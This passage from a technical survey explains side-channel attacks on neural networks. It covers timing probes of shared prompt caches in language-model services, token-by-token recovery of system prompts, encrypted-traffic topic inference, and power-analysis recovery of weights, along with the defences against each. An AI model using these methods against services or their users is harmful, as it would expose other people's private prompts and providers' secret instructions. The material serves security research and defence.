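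| Hadad and Guri | Shape and content of a picture | 70% of the pictures | 1 run | Unknown |
| Sanjaya and Mishra | Membership in the training data | 80,000 recordings | 5 recordings | Known and repeated |
| Fillo and colleagues | One weight | 50,000 traces | 171 traces | Chosen and varied |

In several of these experiments, the "copy" was the target itself. Fillo and colleagues reprogrammed a single board, and Liu and colleagues split one set of recordings into two parts. The profile can lose accuracy even on the same device. When Liu and colleagues removed and reinstalled their measuring equipment, the accuracy for one network fell from 84.4% to 80.0%.

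Maia and colleagues provide the best evidence on separate hardware. They trained their attack on one GTX 1080 graphics card and tested it on another in a different computer. It labelled about 94.5% of the readings correctly, almost as many as when it was trained and tested on the same card. Accuracy was less reliable when training included only other types of card, ranging across six tested cards from 61.3% for the oldest to 93.9% for one with closely related cards in the training data. Adding the oldest card's own traces to the training data raised its accuracy to 96.5%.

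A profile from the wrong machine can also fail completely. Hadad and Guri's classifier labels a picture as portrait if it takes less than about 80 seconds to process, and as square if it takes longer. On a faster AMD processor, portrait pictures took 18 seconds and square ones took 29, so the same rule would label every picture as portrait. An attacker could correct the threshold by profiling an AMD machine, but the cache-miss counter would still not distinguish pictures by content. It showed 4.6 billion misses for both noise and X-rays, probably because the AMD processor has a much larger cache.

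The software has to match too. Maia and colleagues kept the versions of the operating system and neural network libraries constant, because an update can change the signal. An attacker who has profiled a product may therefore have to profile it again after an update.

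## Probing shared caches in language-model services

Attackers can't reach a language model in a data centre with a probe, but anyone with an account can send it prompts. Because of the embedding layer, choosing the prompts doesn't help an attacker isolate weights, but it can reveal what other customers have sent. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) traces this leak to shared caches, a common way of saving computation.

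### Why some prompts get faster replies

A chatbot's language model processes the whole prompt before it answers. For every token, each layer calculates lists of numbers called keys and values, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. These numbers depend only on the token itself and the tokens before it, so two prompts that begin with the same 1,000 tokens have identical keys and values for those tokens.

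Prefix caching stores the keys and values computed for a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. Song and colleagues estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 0.045 milliseconds to process one token on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, but only 0.00035 milliseconds to load that token's stored keys and values. A match of 5,000 tokens would therefore make the first token of the answer arrive about 0.2 seconds sooner.

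If customers share the cache, an attacker can send a guessed prompt and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same opening. The attacker chooses these inputs without knowing the victim's prompt.

### The error rate of a threshold test

In a hypothetical example, the first token takes 300 milliseconds on average if the guess is in the cache and 400 if it isn't. Network delays and server load add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, and the attacker counts every first token that arrives in under 350 milliseconds as a hit.

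The threshold is one standard deviation from both averages, so the attacker misjudges 15.9% of the prompts in the cache and 15.9% of the others. In general, if the averages differ by $\Delta$, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the attacker averages $m$ independent timings, the error rate is

$$P_{\text{error}} = \Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{m}\,\Delta}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Most guesses are wrong, so even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than real hits.

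| Timings per guess | Error rate | False alarms per real hit, if 1 guess in 100 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 19 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 2.3 |
| 9 | 0.13% | 0.13 |

Song and colleagues measured the error rates for a single token, using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on their own server. To cancel the effect of slow changes in server load, they also timed a prompt almost certain not to match and subtracted one time from the other. With one measurement, they identified 88% of the hits and mistook 10% of the misses for hits. With a vote over ten measurements, they identified 99% of the hits and mistook 0.3% of the misses.

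If the ten errors were independent, a majority vote would have reduced the false alarms to about 0.015%, but some disturbances probably affected several measurements in the same way. The error rates also won't apply to every service. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that the size of the leak depends on match length, the model, server load and hardware.

### When the first probe spoils the second

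The cache also stores the attacker's prompts. In the invented example, the first probe of a wrong guess takes about 400 milliseconds and puts the guess in the cache. A second probe of the same guess takes about 300 milliseconds, even though the victim never sent it. Changing the end of the guess doesn't avoid this, because the first probe has already stored the opening.

The attacker has to clear the guess from the cache before repeating the measurement. Song and colleagues did this on their server by sending 15 unrelated requests of about 200 tokens each, which pushed out the old entries within about five seconds. The method worked in all 10,000 tests. But it also removes the victim's entry, so the model has to process the victim's prompt again before the next measurement.

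An attacker can sometimes cause secret text to be cached again. Many chatbots put a fixed, secret instruction called a system prompt in front of whatever the user types. In the experiment, sending the chatbot any message put its system prompt back in the cache, and the attacker then sent the guess directly to the model. The system prompt was therefore a repeated input whose content the attacker didn't know, like the encrypted images in the hypothetical example at the start. An attacker can't do this with another user's private message, which returns to the cache only if that user sends it again.

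One timing measurement can be enough when the matching text is long. Song and colleagues built a document-summarising application on DeepSeek's commercial service that sent all users' requests through one account. The attacker tried to identify which of 200 documents, each about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, another user had submitted. Probing each document once and counting replies under two seconds as hits gave 89% accuracy and a 5% false-alarm rate. The researchers did not try to clear a real service's cache, for ethical reasons.

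Some applications also use a semantic cache, which stores complete answers and returns them for questions with a similar meaning. An attacker can probe this cache several times without clearing it in between by wording the probes differently enough that they don't match each other. Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell that a user had asked about a particular person with a particular illness. One probe detected 81.4% of such requests, and five detected 95.4%. With five probes, the attack also wrongly flagged 15.2% of the requests that named the same person but a different illness.

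### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

An attacker who knows only the opening of a prompt can extend it one token at a time. If each of the next 16 tokens has four plausible candidates, testing the tokens in sequence takes at most 64 guesses, while guessing all 16 together could take 4.3 billion. CPA also reduces the search by recovering weights one at a time, but here each guess depends on earlier results, so the attacker chooses inputs adaptively.

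Song and colleagues trained a small language model on public system prompts to guess the next token. The attack needed an average of 5.57 guesses and 111 queries to recover each token. That is about 20 queries per guess, which matches ten timings of the guess and ten of the comparison prompt.

The attack targeted 200 system prompts and usually recovered little text. For the 100 prompts where it did best, it recovered an average of 11.58 tokens, about the length of a short sentence. The longest recovered passage had 81 tokens. The researchers gave up on a token after 80 failed guesses, and they attribute most failures to the model that suggested candidate tokens rather than to the timing test.

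*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order in which answers arrive instead of their timing. It targets SGLang, a program for running language models that can serve waiting requests in order of how much of each is already in the cache. The attacker sends a batch of candidates that differ only in their last token, surrounded by filler requests that match the cache to the same length as a correct candidate would. If one candidate is right, its answer arrives among the answers to the filler requests, and the answers to the wrong candidates arrive last.

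One batch tests many candidates, so the attacker doesn't need to repeat a probe to average out noise. PromptPeek also uses the attacker's own cache entries to infer whether the victim's prompt is still cached. SGLang removes the entries that have gone unused longest, so if an earlier wrong guess is gone, the victim's older prompt probably is too, and the attacker moves on to another target.

On a server with simulated users, Wu and colleagues report average success rates of 99% when the attacker knew the prompt's template and wanted the user's entries, 98% when the attacker knew the entries and wanted the template, and 95% with no prior knowledge. The 99% includes prompts that the attack recovered only in part. With one known template, the attacker needed 60 requests to find a person's gender, age, weight and height. The method depends on the order in which the server handles requests, so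 it would not work on a service that processes them as they arrive.

### Auditing commercial services

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They played both victim and attacker, which let them use a new prompt of 5,000 random letters for every measurement. This avoided contamination, because it was practically impossible for anyone else to have sent a prompt with the same opening.

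In the main tests, the "victim" sent a prompt and the "attacker" then sent one that shared its first 95%. The researchers compared 250 of these response times with 250 for entirely new prompts, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_t \big(F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t)\big)$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of replies that arrived within time $t$. Gu and colleagues required a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100 million. With 250 timings in each group, this requires a gap of roughly 27 percentage points between the groups.

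Researchers auditing these services detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, at least one model shared its cache among all customers. At OpenAI, this was an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for searching. The OpenAI chat model they tested shared its cache only within an organisation. The audit also revealed a part of the embedding model's architecture that OpenAI had not disclosed. Because texts with different endings could reuse the same cached opening, the model's processing of each token could not depend on later tokens.

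Gu and colleagues used average precision to measure how well an attacker could recognise cache hits. Precision is the share of suspected hits that are real, averaged here over every threshold from strict to lenient. The score was around 0.8 for most services, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. The score fell towards chance for prompts much shorter than 1,000 tokens.

The researchers could not recover prompts token by token because they could not reliably detect one additional token over the internet. They thought Song and colleagues' extraction attack was unlikely to threaten real services, because it ran without internet delays and required clearing the cache. Those objections apply less to the document test, which used a real service and long matches. Gu and colleagues found no timing difference at DeepSeek with 5,000-token prompts, possibly because the prompts were too short.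 Song and colleagues' documents were several times longer.

At least five providers made changes after the audit, for example by no longer sharing caches between organisations. OpenAI fixed the problem in its search model before the results were published.

### Shared accounts in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI had separated its caches by organisation and Anthropic had separated them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. But many customers now reach these models through a relay, which is a company or program that forwards requests to several providers. If the relay uses one provider account for all its customers, they share a cache, as the users of the document-summarising application did.

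*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source relay programs. None gave each customer a separate provider account by default. With a shared account, all five let one customer detect another's prompts at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers also tested 28 model listings on OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, and found the leak in 12, which carried 33.7% of the traffic they considered.

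These attacks mostly don't need timing measurements, because providers report how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache. In one study, researchers controlled two customer accounts and used four requests for each test.

| Request | Tokens from the cache if customers share it | Tokens from the cache if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| First customer sends a new random prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Second customer sends the same prompt | Many | 0 |
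| First customer repeats it | Many | Many |
| Second customer sends an unrelated prompt | 0 | 0 |

The third request confirms that the cache is working, and the fourth rules out a service that reports cached tokens for every prompt.

To recover unknown text, an attacker has to separate the victim's cache entries from their own. Sun and colleagues compared two histories, one with the victim's prompt and the attacker's earlier probes, and one with only the corresponding probes. They counted a match as evidence only if it appeared with the first history but not the second. On one commercial route, they recovered eight tokens in a row from a test prompt with 65,536 possible values.

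Providers usually store only prompt openings above a minimum length, which was 256 or 1,024 tokens on the routes in the study. This minimum does little to stop attacks on coding assistants, which put thousands of tokens of publicly known instructions before the user's request. Some caches also report matches only in larger blocks, so the attacker must guess several tokens together. Sun and colleagues do not consider this a security measure, because the attacker can still test whether someone has sent a complete known document.

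### What separate caches and added delay cost

Giving every user a separate cache prevents these attacks, unless a relay combines many people into one "user". Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to preserve most of the benefit of caching, since strangers rarely send prompts with long identical openings, but *CachePrune* (2026) reports that they remove most of the efficiency gain. The difference probably depends on the workload, because users of the same coding assistant all send the same instructions.

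*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes a cheaper option, which is to share some entries and separate the rest. An operator could, for example, share only the entries for the public instructions. vLLM, another widely used program for running language models, lets an operator attach a secret value called a salt to a request, and only requests with the same salt can share entries (*Governing the KV Cache*, 2026). Sun and colleagues calculated from 5,713 recorded requests that separating the caches after the public part would raise costs by only 1.7% to 2.5%.

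Providers could also delay replies to cached prompts so that they take as long as any others. Caching would still save computing time, but users would no longer get faster replies. Anthropic says its cache reduces delays by up to 85% for long prompts, so hiding that difference could make a reply take almost seven times as long as necessary. *Mirage* (2026) proposes disguising the timing only after the system detects a pattern of probing. Neither approach helps if the service still reports the number of cached tokens.

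Song and colleagues tried sharing entries only in groups of several tokens, which makes each guess harder. In a simulation, requiring four tokens instead of one reduced the recovery rate from 91.5% to 49.0%.

### Reading encrypted traffic without sending anything

Someone who can watch a user's internet connection can learn something about a chatbot's answers without probing the cache. Chatbots usually send answers in small pieces as the model produces them. Encryption hides the text but adds only a constant number of bytes, so the size of each packet reveals the length of the piece inside.

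In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used packet sizes to reconstruct 29% of the answers from commercial assistants and infer the topic of 55%, according to the survey *From Models to Services* (2026). Some services send several tokens in each packet, which hides the length of each token. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) therefore tried to identify only a conversation's topic, using the sequence of packet sizes and the pauses between packets.

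Their attack requires profiling with labelled prompts, which the attacker can send from an ordinary account. The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times, along with 11,716 questions on other topics. They inserted extra spaces at random so that the providers' caches wouldn't affect the recordings. They then trained a classifier on 80 of the versions and tested it on the other 20. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's prompt and needs to observe it only once.

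The researchers tested the attack on 28 models. Its average precision, the same measure used in the audit, was above 97% for 17 of them, and the lowest score was 71.2%. Packet sizes were much more informative than timing.

The target topic would be far rarer in real traffic than in the experiment. McDonald and Bar Or project that for 17 models, an attacker could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms, even with 10,000 other conversations for each target. The test was too small to establish this. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when the attacker tries to find half of the target conversations instead of a fifth. One false alarm among about 2,340 ordinary questions (a fifth of the total) would produce this drop.

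A projection of 100% therefore seems to mean that no false alarm occurred among roughly 2,340 questions. A classifier that raises one false alarm per 1,000 conversations would raise none in a test of that size about 10% of the time. If that classifier found a fifth of the targets, and there were 10,000 ordinary conversations for each target, only 2% of its alarms would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about the projection, although they expect more training data to improve the attack.

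Separate caches offer no protection here, because the leak is in the answer's packets. The researchers tested three other defences.

| Defence | Model | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random extra text in each packet | GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Five tokens per packet | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Additional fake packets | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.1% | 93.3% |

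These defences worked unusually poorly for GPT-4o mini, but sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most other models. Fake packets don't slow the answer but typically double or triple the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or consider the risk that remains after adding random text too small to matter with current methods.

All these recordings predate the providers' fixes. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to make changes, and several had not replied by November.

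## Which deployments allow known, repeated or chosen inputs

An attacker needs both a signal to measure and some access to the inputs to recover weights, and many deployments provide only one. For example, a chatbot customer can type anything but has no probe near the chip. A technician who services security cameras can attach a probe but has little control over the exact numbers that enter the network.

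The table compares five settings. An input counts as repeated only if exactly the same numbers enter the network again.

| Setting | Power or emission traces | Known inputs | Repeated inputs | Chosen inputs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased device with a data port | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Jetson boards (Horvath and colleagues) |
| Sealed device fed by a sensor | Yes | Only by tapping the sensor's line | The scene repeats, the numbers don't | Only roughly | Portable ultrasound machine (Horváth and colleagues) |
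| Remote service | No | The attacker's own | Yes | Yes | The 17 services that Gu and colleagues audited |
| Processor or FPGA shared with other customers | Sometimes, through software or a neighbouring circuit | Only if the attacker can also query the victim's model | Same condition | Same condition | Power attack on cloud FPGAs (Mohammadi and colleagues) |
| Machine run by the attacker | Yes | Only if the attacker can query the model | Same condition | Same condition | Cloud providers as attackers (Horváth and colleagues) |

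The two examples from Horváth and colleagues are scenarios in their survey, not experiments.

### Devices that anyone can buy

The owner of a device can open it, run it for weeks and feed it any data its port accepts. Horvath and colleagues removed the heatsinks from their Jetson boards, cooled the chips with a fan and placed a probe between two capacitors. They assumed that the attacker owns a second, identical board to find out when each weight leaks. After they reported the attack, Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access. A company that sells cameras or drones can't follow that advice, because its customers have physical access and any of them could be an attacker.

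Many attackers won't need a side channel. *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that 34% to 76% of the models inside apps from three app stores had no protection, so anyone could unpack the app and copy the model file. Encrypting the file helps only until the app loads the model into memory, where an attacker with control of the phone can search for it.

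Side channels become useful once the manufacturer has closed these easier routes. *BLACKJACK* (Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for protecting small processors, gives the example of Texas Instruments microcontrollers that require a password to use the debugging port. Such a chip still draws power while running the network, and its data port still accepts inputs.

Published attacks may also be harder to carry out than they look. Nayan and colleagues list 14 that use side channels or intercept data inside a device. Three of these had released code, and Nayan and colleagues reproduced two.

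### Devices fed by a camera or microphone

A sealed device with no data port takes its inputs from a sensor. In the ultrasound example, a hospital employee attaches a probe to the machine to measure the chip while it processes scans. The employee can scan the same object repeatedly, but the network's inputs will differ slightly each time.

With a camera, the differences have several causes. Random sensor noise shifts individual pixels from frame to frame. Automatic exposure adjusts the whole picture based on its overall brightness, so brightening one corner of a test image can darken the corners the attacker wanted to keep constant. Software then resizes the picture, mixing neighbouring pixels, and rescales their values.

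Timing also makes it hard to repeat an input exactly through a microphone. Speech software typically cuts the sound into short windows and calculates the strength of each frequency in every window. If a new window starts every 160 samples, a replayed recording can begin at any of 160 positions relative to the windows, and each position gives slightly different values.

These variations most hinder attacks that hold part of the input fixed. Suppose an attacker wants three pixels to stay constant while a fourth varies, and noise leaves each pixel unchanged in 30% of frames. All three are correct in only 2.7% of frames, so the attacker needs 37 times as many traces. The attacker also can't identify the usable frames by looking at the scene.

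Switching-point searches suffer even more, because their steps soon become smaller than the noise.

CPA requires varied inputs, which a camera in a busy place supplies. To learn the exact values, the attacker has to tap the line between the camera and the processor, which works only if the line is unencrypted. If the processor doesn't check where its data come from, the attacker can also replace the camera with hardware that imitates it, and so gain the same access to the sealed device that a data port would give.

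### Remote services

Customers of a remote service can choose and repeat inputs, although with a language model they can choose only tokens. They cannot measure the chip's voltage or electromagnetic field over an internet connection, so they get no power traces. Even the long-distance experiment in *Kraken* needed an antenna within a metre of the graphics card.

Attackers can still observe what the service sends back, including its answers, their timing and sometimes a count of cached tokens. They can try to reconstruct a model from its answers alone, and *Kraken* points out that providers can counter this by limiting requests or making the answers less precise. Less precise answers would not weaken a power attack, because the leakage comes from the calculations before the answer.

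### Chips shared with other customers

Some cloud customers can measure power without touching the hardware. All the circuits on an FPGA share a power supply, so when one customer's circuit draws more power, the voltage drops slightly and other circuits slow down. A second customer on the same chip can build a circuit that measures its own speed and use it as a power sensor.

Mohammadi and colleagues cite an attack that used remote power measurements to steal the inputs of neural networks on cloud FPGAs. To recover weights by correlation power analysis (CPA), an attacker would need known inputs as well as power measurements. The attacker might get known inputs by becoming a customer of the victim, for example if the victim runs a public image-recognition service on the chip.

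Attackers can similarly use the power figures that processors report to software. DeepTheft used these figures to recover architectures, and *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2023 study by Zhang, Ding and Fei that extracted models through software-based power measurements. The reported figures are far coarser than a probe's readings. If a counter updates a thousand times per second, a processor running at two gigahertz completes two million clock cycles between updates. That is about a hundred times as many cycles as between readings from Maia and colleagues' magnetic sensor, which was already too slow for CPA.

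Both routes depend on decisions by the provider. It can avoid putting two customers on the same FPGA, which removes the neighbouring sensor, or it can inspect circuits before loading them. An operating system can restrict the power figures to administrators, round them or update them less often. If these measures keep an attacker from measuring the signal, access to the inputs doesn't help.

Attackers who share hardware with the victim can also extract information without measuring power. In *Leaky DNN*, the attacker's program takes turns with the victim's on a graphics processor, and the delays when the processor switches between them reveal the sizes of the victim's layers. Other attacks check the processor's cache for parts of a shared software library that the victim's network loads as it runs. Both kinds of attack recover the network's architecture, so the attacker doesn't need to know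 the victim's data.

### When the operator is the attacker

A cloud provider has the same physical access to its machines as the owner of a Jetson board. It can also stop other programs that would add noise, and install whatever cooling it needs after removing a heatsink. *Kraken* warns that an attacker who removes the heatsink without suitable equipment could overheat the graphics card.

If the connections inside the machine are unencrypted, the provider can read the traffic on them instead of placing a probe over the chip. The Hermes attack, listed by Nayan and colleagues, recovers a whole model from the traffic between the CPU and the GPU.

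Confidential computing is meant to protect customers from the operator. The hardware encrypts the memory a customer's program uses and prevents the operator's software from reading it. But the chip has to decrypt the weights and inputs before it can multiply them, so memory encryption alone doesn't stop power consumption from depending on their values.

The operator's access to the inputs depends on who may use the model. If the public can use it, the operator can create an ordinary account and send chosen inputs while measuring its own machine. If only the customer's staff can query the model, over an encrypted connection, the operator doesn't know the inputs. It also can't repeat them, because modern encrypted connections reject replayed messages. Direct CPA on the weights then fails because it needs known inputs, but attacks that recover the architecture or classify an input from a single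 trace could still work.

The size of the hardware is another obstacle. Horvath and colleagues expect their method to extend to data-centre graphics processors, but a large model keeps many more parts of the chip busy than a network on a Jetson does. They suggest that an attacker might have to record from several probes in parallel, at a higher cost.

### Limiting how often the network runs

A manufacturer can't always prevent measurement but may be able to restrict the inputs. The simplest restriction is a rate limit. The table shows how long it takes to record different numbers of traces.

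| Traces | Example | 1,000 per second | 23 per second | 1 per second | 10 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Small network on a microcontroller | 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 300,000 | 8-bit weights on a Jetson Orin Nano | 5 minutes | 3.6 hours | 3.5 days | 3 weeks |
| 12 million | Simulated attack on a trained EfficientNet | 3.3 hours | 6 days | 139 days | 2.3 years |

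Ganesan and colleagues report the first number and a recording speed of about 1,000 traces per second. The rate of 23 per second is the average for Horvath and colleagues' largest experiment, assuming they recorded all 20 million traces in the ten days they mention.

A limit of ten inferences per minute would therefore delay an attack on noisy hardware by years, but an attack on a simple microcontroller by only minutes. It would not hinder attacks that need only one trace, such as those that classify a victim's picture.

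Many products can't work under such a limit in any case. A camera that analyses 30 frames per second runs its network 2.6 million times a day and would produce 12 million traces in less than five days of normal use. The limit has to cover multiplications as well as inferences because, as Horvath and colleagues point out, processing several pictures at once puts more partial sums into a single trace, which a better attack might exploit.

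Rate limits work better for ciphers than for neural networks, because a device can replace its key after a set number of uses. If an attack needs 300,000 traces and the device changes its key every 10,000 messages, the attacker never collects enough traces of one key. Even a stolen key can't decrypt messages encrypted with its replacement. Replacing a network's weights requires training a new network, and an attacker who stole the old one can still use it, for example to classify images.

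ReLU networks might allow a partial substitute, because the next layer can cancel a change in the scale of a neuron's weights. If the device picked new scales every few thousand inferences, fewer traces would share the same weights. This is only a suggestion, and networks with 8-bit weights allow little rescaling.

### Checking where inputs come from

A device can require every input to carry a cryptographic signature from a trusted source, such as its own camera module, so that attackers can't feed it their own data. This prevents them from setting some inputs to zero or searching for a neuron's switching point, unless they can produce the necessary values through the sensor.

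It would also stop a timing attack that Ganesan and colleagues describe. On some processors, a floating-point multiplication takes 124 clock cycles instead of 10 when the result is too small for the normal format. The attacker adjusts an input until the multiplication slows down, then calculates the weight from that input value.

A signature proves who sent the data but doesn't hide it. An attacker who taps the line can still read signed frames and use them as known inputs for CPA. The camera also has to encrypt the frames so that the attacker doesn't know their exact values.

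A signature doesn't stop replays either, because an old frame keeps its valid signature. The device can reject repeats by requiring a new serial number in each signed message. This stops an attacker who has only a few captured inputs and wants to run each one thousands of times. It has little effect on CPA with plenty of varied inputs, since averaging repeats doesn't reduce the number of side-channel recordings such an attack needs.

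Rejecting repeats without signatures is even weaker, because an attacker who can create inputs only has to change one unimportant pixel for the device to treat a picture as new. In a switching-point search, they could then collect their repeated readings from almost identical pictures.

### Adding noise to the inputs

A device could also add a small random number to each input before the first layer. This gives no protection if the attacker knows the numbers, for example because the device generates them from a predictable starting value. The attacker then adds the same numbers to the known inputs and runs CPA on the results.

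Noise that the attacker doesn't know makes CPA harder but doesn't necessarily stop it. Suppose the weight is 3 and the device adds −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Known input | Possible products | Bits set to 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12, 15, 18 | 2, 4, 2 | 2.67 |
| 7 | 18, 21, 24 | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 27, 30, 33 | 4, 4, 2 | 3.33 |

The attacker can't predict the number of bits in any one trace, but the average still depends on the known input. They can calculate these averages for each candidate weight and use them as the predictions. Noise lowers the correlation, and if it cuts the correlation in half, the attacker needs about four times as many traces.

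More noise would protect the weights better but make the network's answers worse. Noise from a camera's sensor has the same effect as noise the device adds on purpose, so an attacker who knows only the scene might still succeed.

Unknown noise is much more effective against switching-point searches. Near the switching point, the same input sometimes gives a zero output and sometimes a positive one, so the attacker must estimate where the two become equally common. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of readings. Locating the point to a thousandth of the noise's typical size therefore takes on the order of a million readings, whereas in a noise-free search, halving the search interval ten more times improves precision by the same factor of 1,000.

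### Shuffling the multiplications

Other defences protect the calculation itself, whatever the attacker knows about the inputs. Shuffling, for example, performs the multiplications in a new random order for each inference.

Ganesan and colleagues tested this on a Cortex-M0+, a simple microcontroller. They recovered every weight of a small, unprotected network from 100 traces. They then found a flaw in how software shuffling chooses the order. The standard method divides a random number by a known count and keeps the remainder. The chip has no division circuit, so it divides through a series of subtractions and shifts whose duration and power consumption depend on the random number.

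Classifiers trained on the device's division traces identified the random numbers from a single trace with 100% accuracy. An attacker who knows the order can put the multiplications back in sequence and run CPA as usual. Software shuffling also made inference 40% to 271% slower in seven programs, with an average of 101%.

BLACKJACK moves the shuffling into hardware and avoids the division. It splits a neuron's weights into 16 groups and keeps a counter for each one. Before each multiplication, a random number picks a group, the processor uses the next weight in that group, and the counter moves on. With ten weights in two groups of five, this gives

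$$\frac{10!}{5!\,5!} = 252$$

possible orders. The design slows inference by only 0.56% on average and adds 2.46% to the chip's area and 3.28% to its power consumption.

The paper says BLACKJACK would make an attack take centuries. For a single neuron with 64 weights in completely random order, it estimates $4 \times 10^{78}$ years at 1,000 traces per second. This calculation assumes that the attacker needs one trace for every possible order, but CPA does not require that.

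If a device processes 64 weights in random order, the target weight comes first in one trace out of 64. The register then holds only that weight's product, so the attacker doesn't need to know which weights come later. As a rough estimate, random ordering divides the correlation by 64 and multiplies the number of traces needed by about 64², or 4,096. By the standard formula, an attack that needs 100 traces without random ordering has a correlation of about 0.49. Dividing that correlation by 64 raises the number of traces needed to about 475,000, which take eight minutes to record at 1,000 per second.

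The experiments don't settle which estimate is closer. In a test with 16 weights, the attack succeeded on unprotected weights after 30 traces but failed on shuffled weights with 200 and, according to the researchers, with 1,000. The same estimate predicts that an attacker would need about 12,000. The test also used an ordinary chip, which processed the weights in random orders that the researchers had loaded in advance.

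The counters weaken the protection further for some weights. Each group always starts with the same weight, so the first multiplication in a neuron uses one of only 16 weights, even if the neuron has hundreds.

BLACKJACK also shuffles the order of the neurons, which the single-neuron estimate leaves out. The attacker would then measure a mixture of weights from neurons that share their inputs, and CPA could fail as it did in Brosch and colleagues' experiments with such neurons. A whole layer is therefore probably much better protected than the eight-minute estimate suggests, but the number of possible orders doesn't measure that protection.

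### Skipping multiplications at random

Casalino and colleagues broke MACPruning, a defence that Ding and colleagues proposed in 2025. The defence relies on some pixels having little effect on a network's answer. In the first layer, the device always processes the important pixels and skips each unimportant one with a fixed probability. The same multiplication then happens at different times in different traces, and the attacker doesn't know which products have gone into a partial sum.

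The weakness is that the device behaves differently for the two kinds of pixels. The program checks whether a pixel is important, and if it isn't, the program also checks whether to skip it. Important, processed and skipped pixels therefore leave patterns of different lengths and shapes in the trace. Casalino and colleagues' attack uses these patterns in four steps:

1. The attacker identifies the three patterns from knowledge of the program and the chip.
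2. They compare each part of every trace with the patterns and label it.
3. They set the skipped pixels to zero in their list of inputs, which makes the partial sums predictable again.
4. They cut out the sections with important pixels and join them together, so that the same weight appears at the same place in every trace.

After that, ordinary CPA works. The researchers tested the attack on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller with random, known inputs and 50,000 traces per experiment. They targeted 35 weights, seven in each of five neurons, and 25 of those weights were important.

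| Attack | Important weights recovered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CPA on the protected network | 3 of 25 |
| CPA after sorting the traces | 24 of 25 |

The attack had also failed to recover the one remaining weight from the unprotected network, so the defence probably wasn't the reason. The attack even recovered the ten unimportant weights it targeted. On this chip, a weight still affected the signal during the next multiplication, and an important pixel happened to follow each unimportant one.

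This accidental leak becomes much weaker if $k$ other unimportant pixels come in between. If the device skips each of them with probability one half, the attacker needs about $2^k$ times as many traces, because only traces in which the device skips all $k$ are useful.

The experiment has limits. Casalino and colleagues wrote their own version of MACPruning because the original program wasn't public. When attacking each weight, they supplied the correct values of all earlier weights. They targeted only the first eight positions in each neuron, excluding the first.

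The researchers argue that removing the visible checks from the program wouldn't solve the problem, because processing a pixel and skipping it still take different operations. An attacker who can tell these apart only has to look for pixels that the device never skips. If the device skips a pixel half the time at random, the chance that it never skips that pixel in 20 inferences is about one in a million, so a few dozen traces would reveal which pixels are important. The researchers describe this version of the attack but didn't test it.

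### Masking the data

Masking replaces each value with random parts called shares. Suppose a device uses numbers from 0 to 15 and wraps around to 0 after 15. It can split the input 5 into 12 and 9, since 12 + 9 = 21, which wraps around to 5. Multiplying both shares by a weight of 3 gives 36 and 27, which wrap around to 4 and 11. Their sum is 15, the correct product of 3 and 5.

The device picks a new first share at random each time, so each share on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 15, which would not be true if the device only added a little noise to the input. The average leakage of one share is therefore the same for every input, and CPA cannot use the known values to predict how it varies. Masking protects against attackers who know, repeat or choose the inputs, as long as it covers every step and the shares leak separately.

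Masking every step adds a lot of computation. Multiplication by a weight works on each share separately, but ReLU depends on the sign of the complete sum, which neither share contains. In *MaskedNet*, Dubey and colleagues masked most of a network that had one-bit weights, which raised the inference time from 3,192 to 7,248 clock cycles. They protected the top bit of certain shares only by hiding, which makes a signal harder to see without randomising the data. After 40,000 traces, a statistical test could distinguish the two values of that bit. They note that their board had unusually little noise and that an attack on a real product would need more traces.

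The same group's *BoMaNet* (2020) masks the whole network by breaking every addition down into simple logical operations. The design is only 3.5% slower than the unprotected one, but its reported area overhead is 5.9×. Ganesan and colleagues cite another masked accelerator, by Maji and colleagues, that covers only fully connected layers and has overheads of 1.4× in time and 1.64× in area.

| Defence | Result of the tests | Reported cost |
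|---|---|---|
| Software shuffling | Attack restores the original order | 101% more time on average |
| BLACKJACK | No weights recovered with up to 1,000 traces | 0.56% more time, 2.46% more area |
| *MaskedNet* | Unmasked part leaks after 40,000 traces | 2.3 times the running time |
| *BoMaNet* | Tested with 2 million traces | 3.5% more time, 5.9× area overhead |

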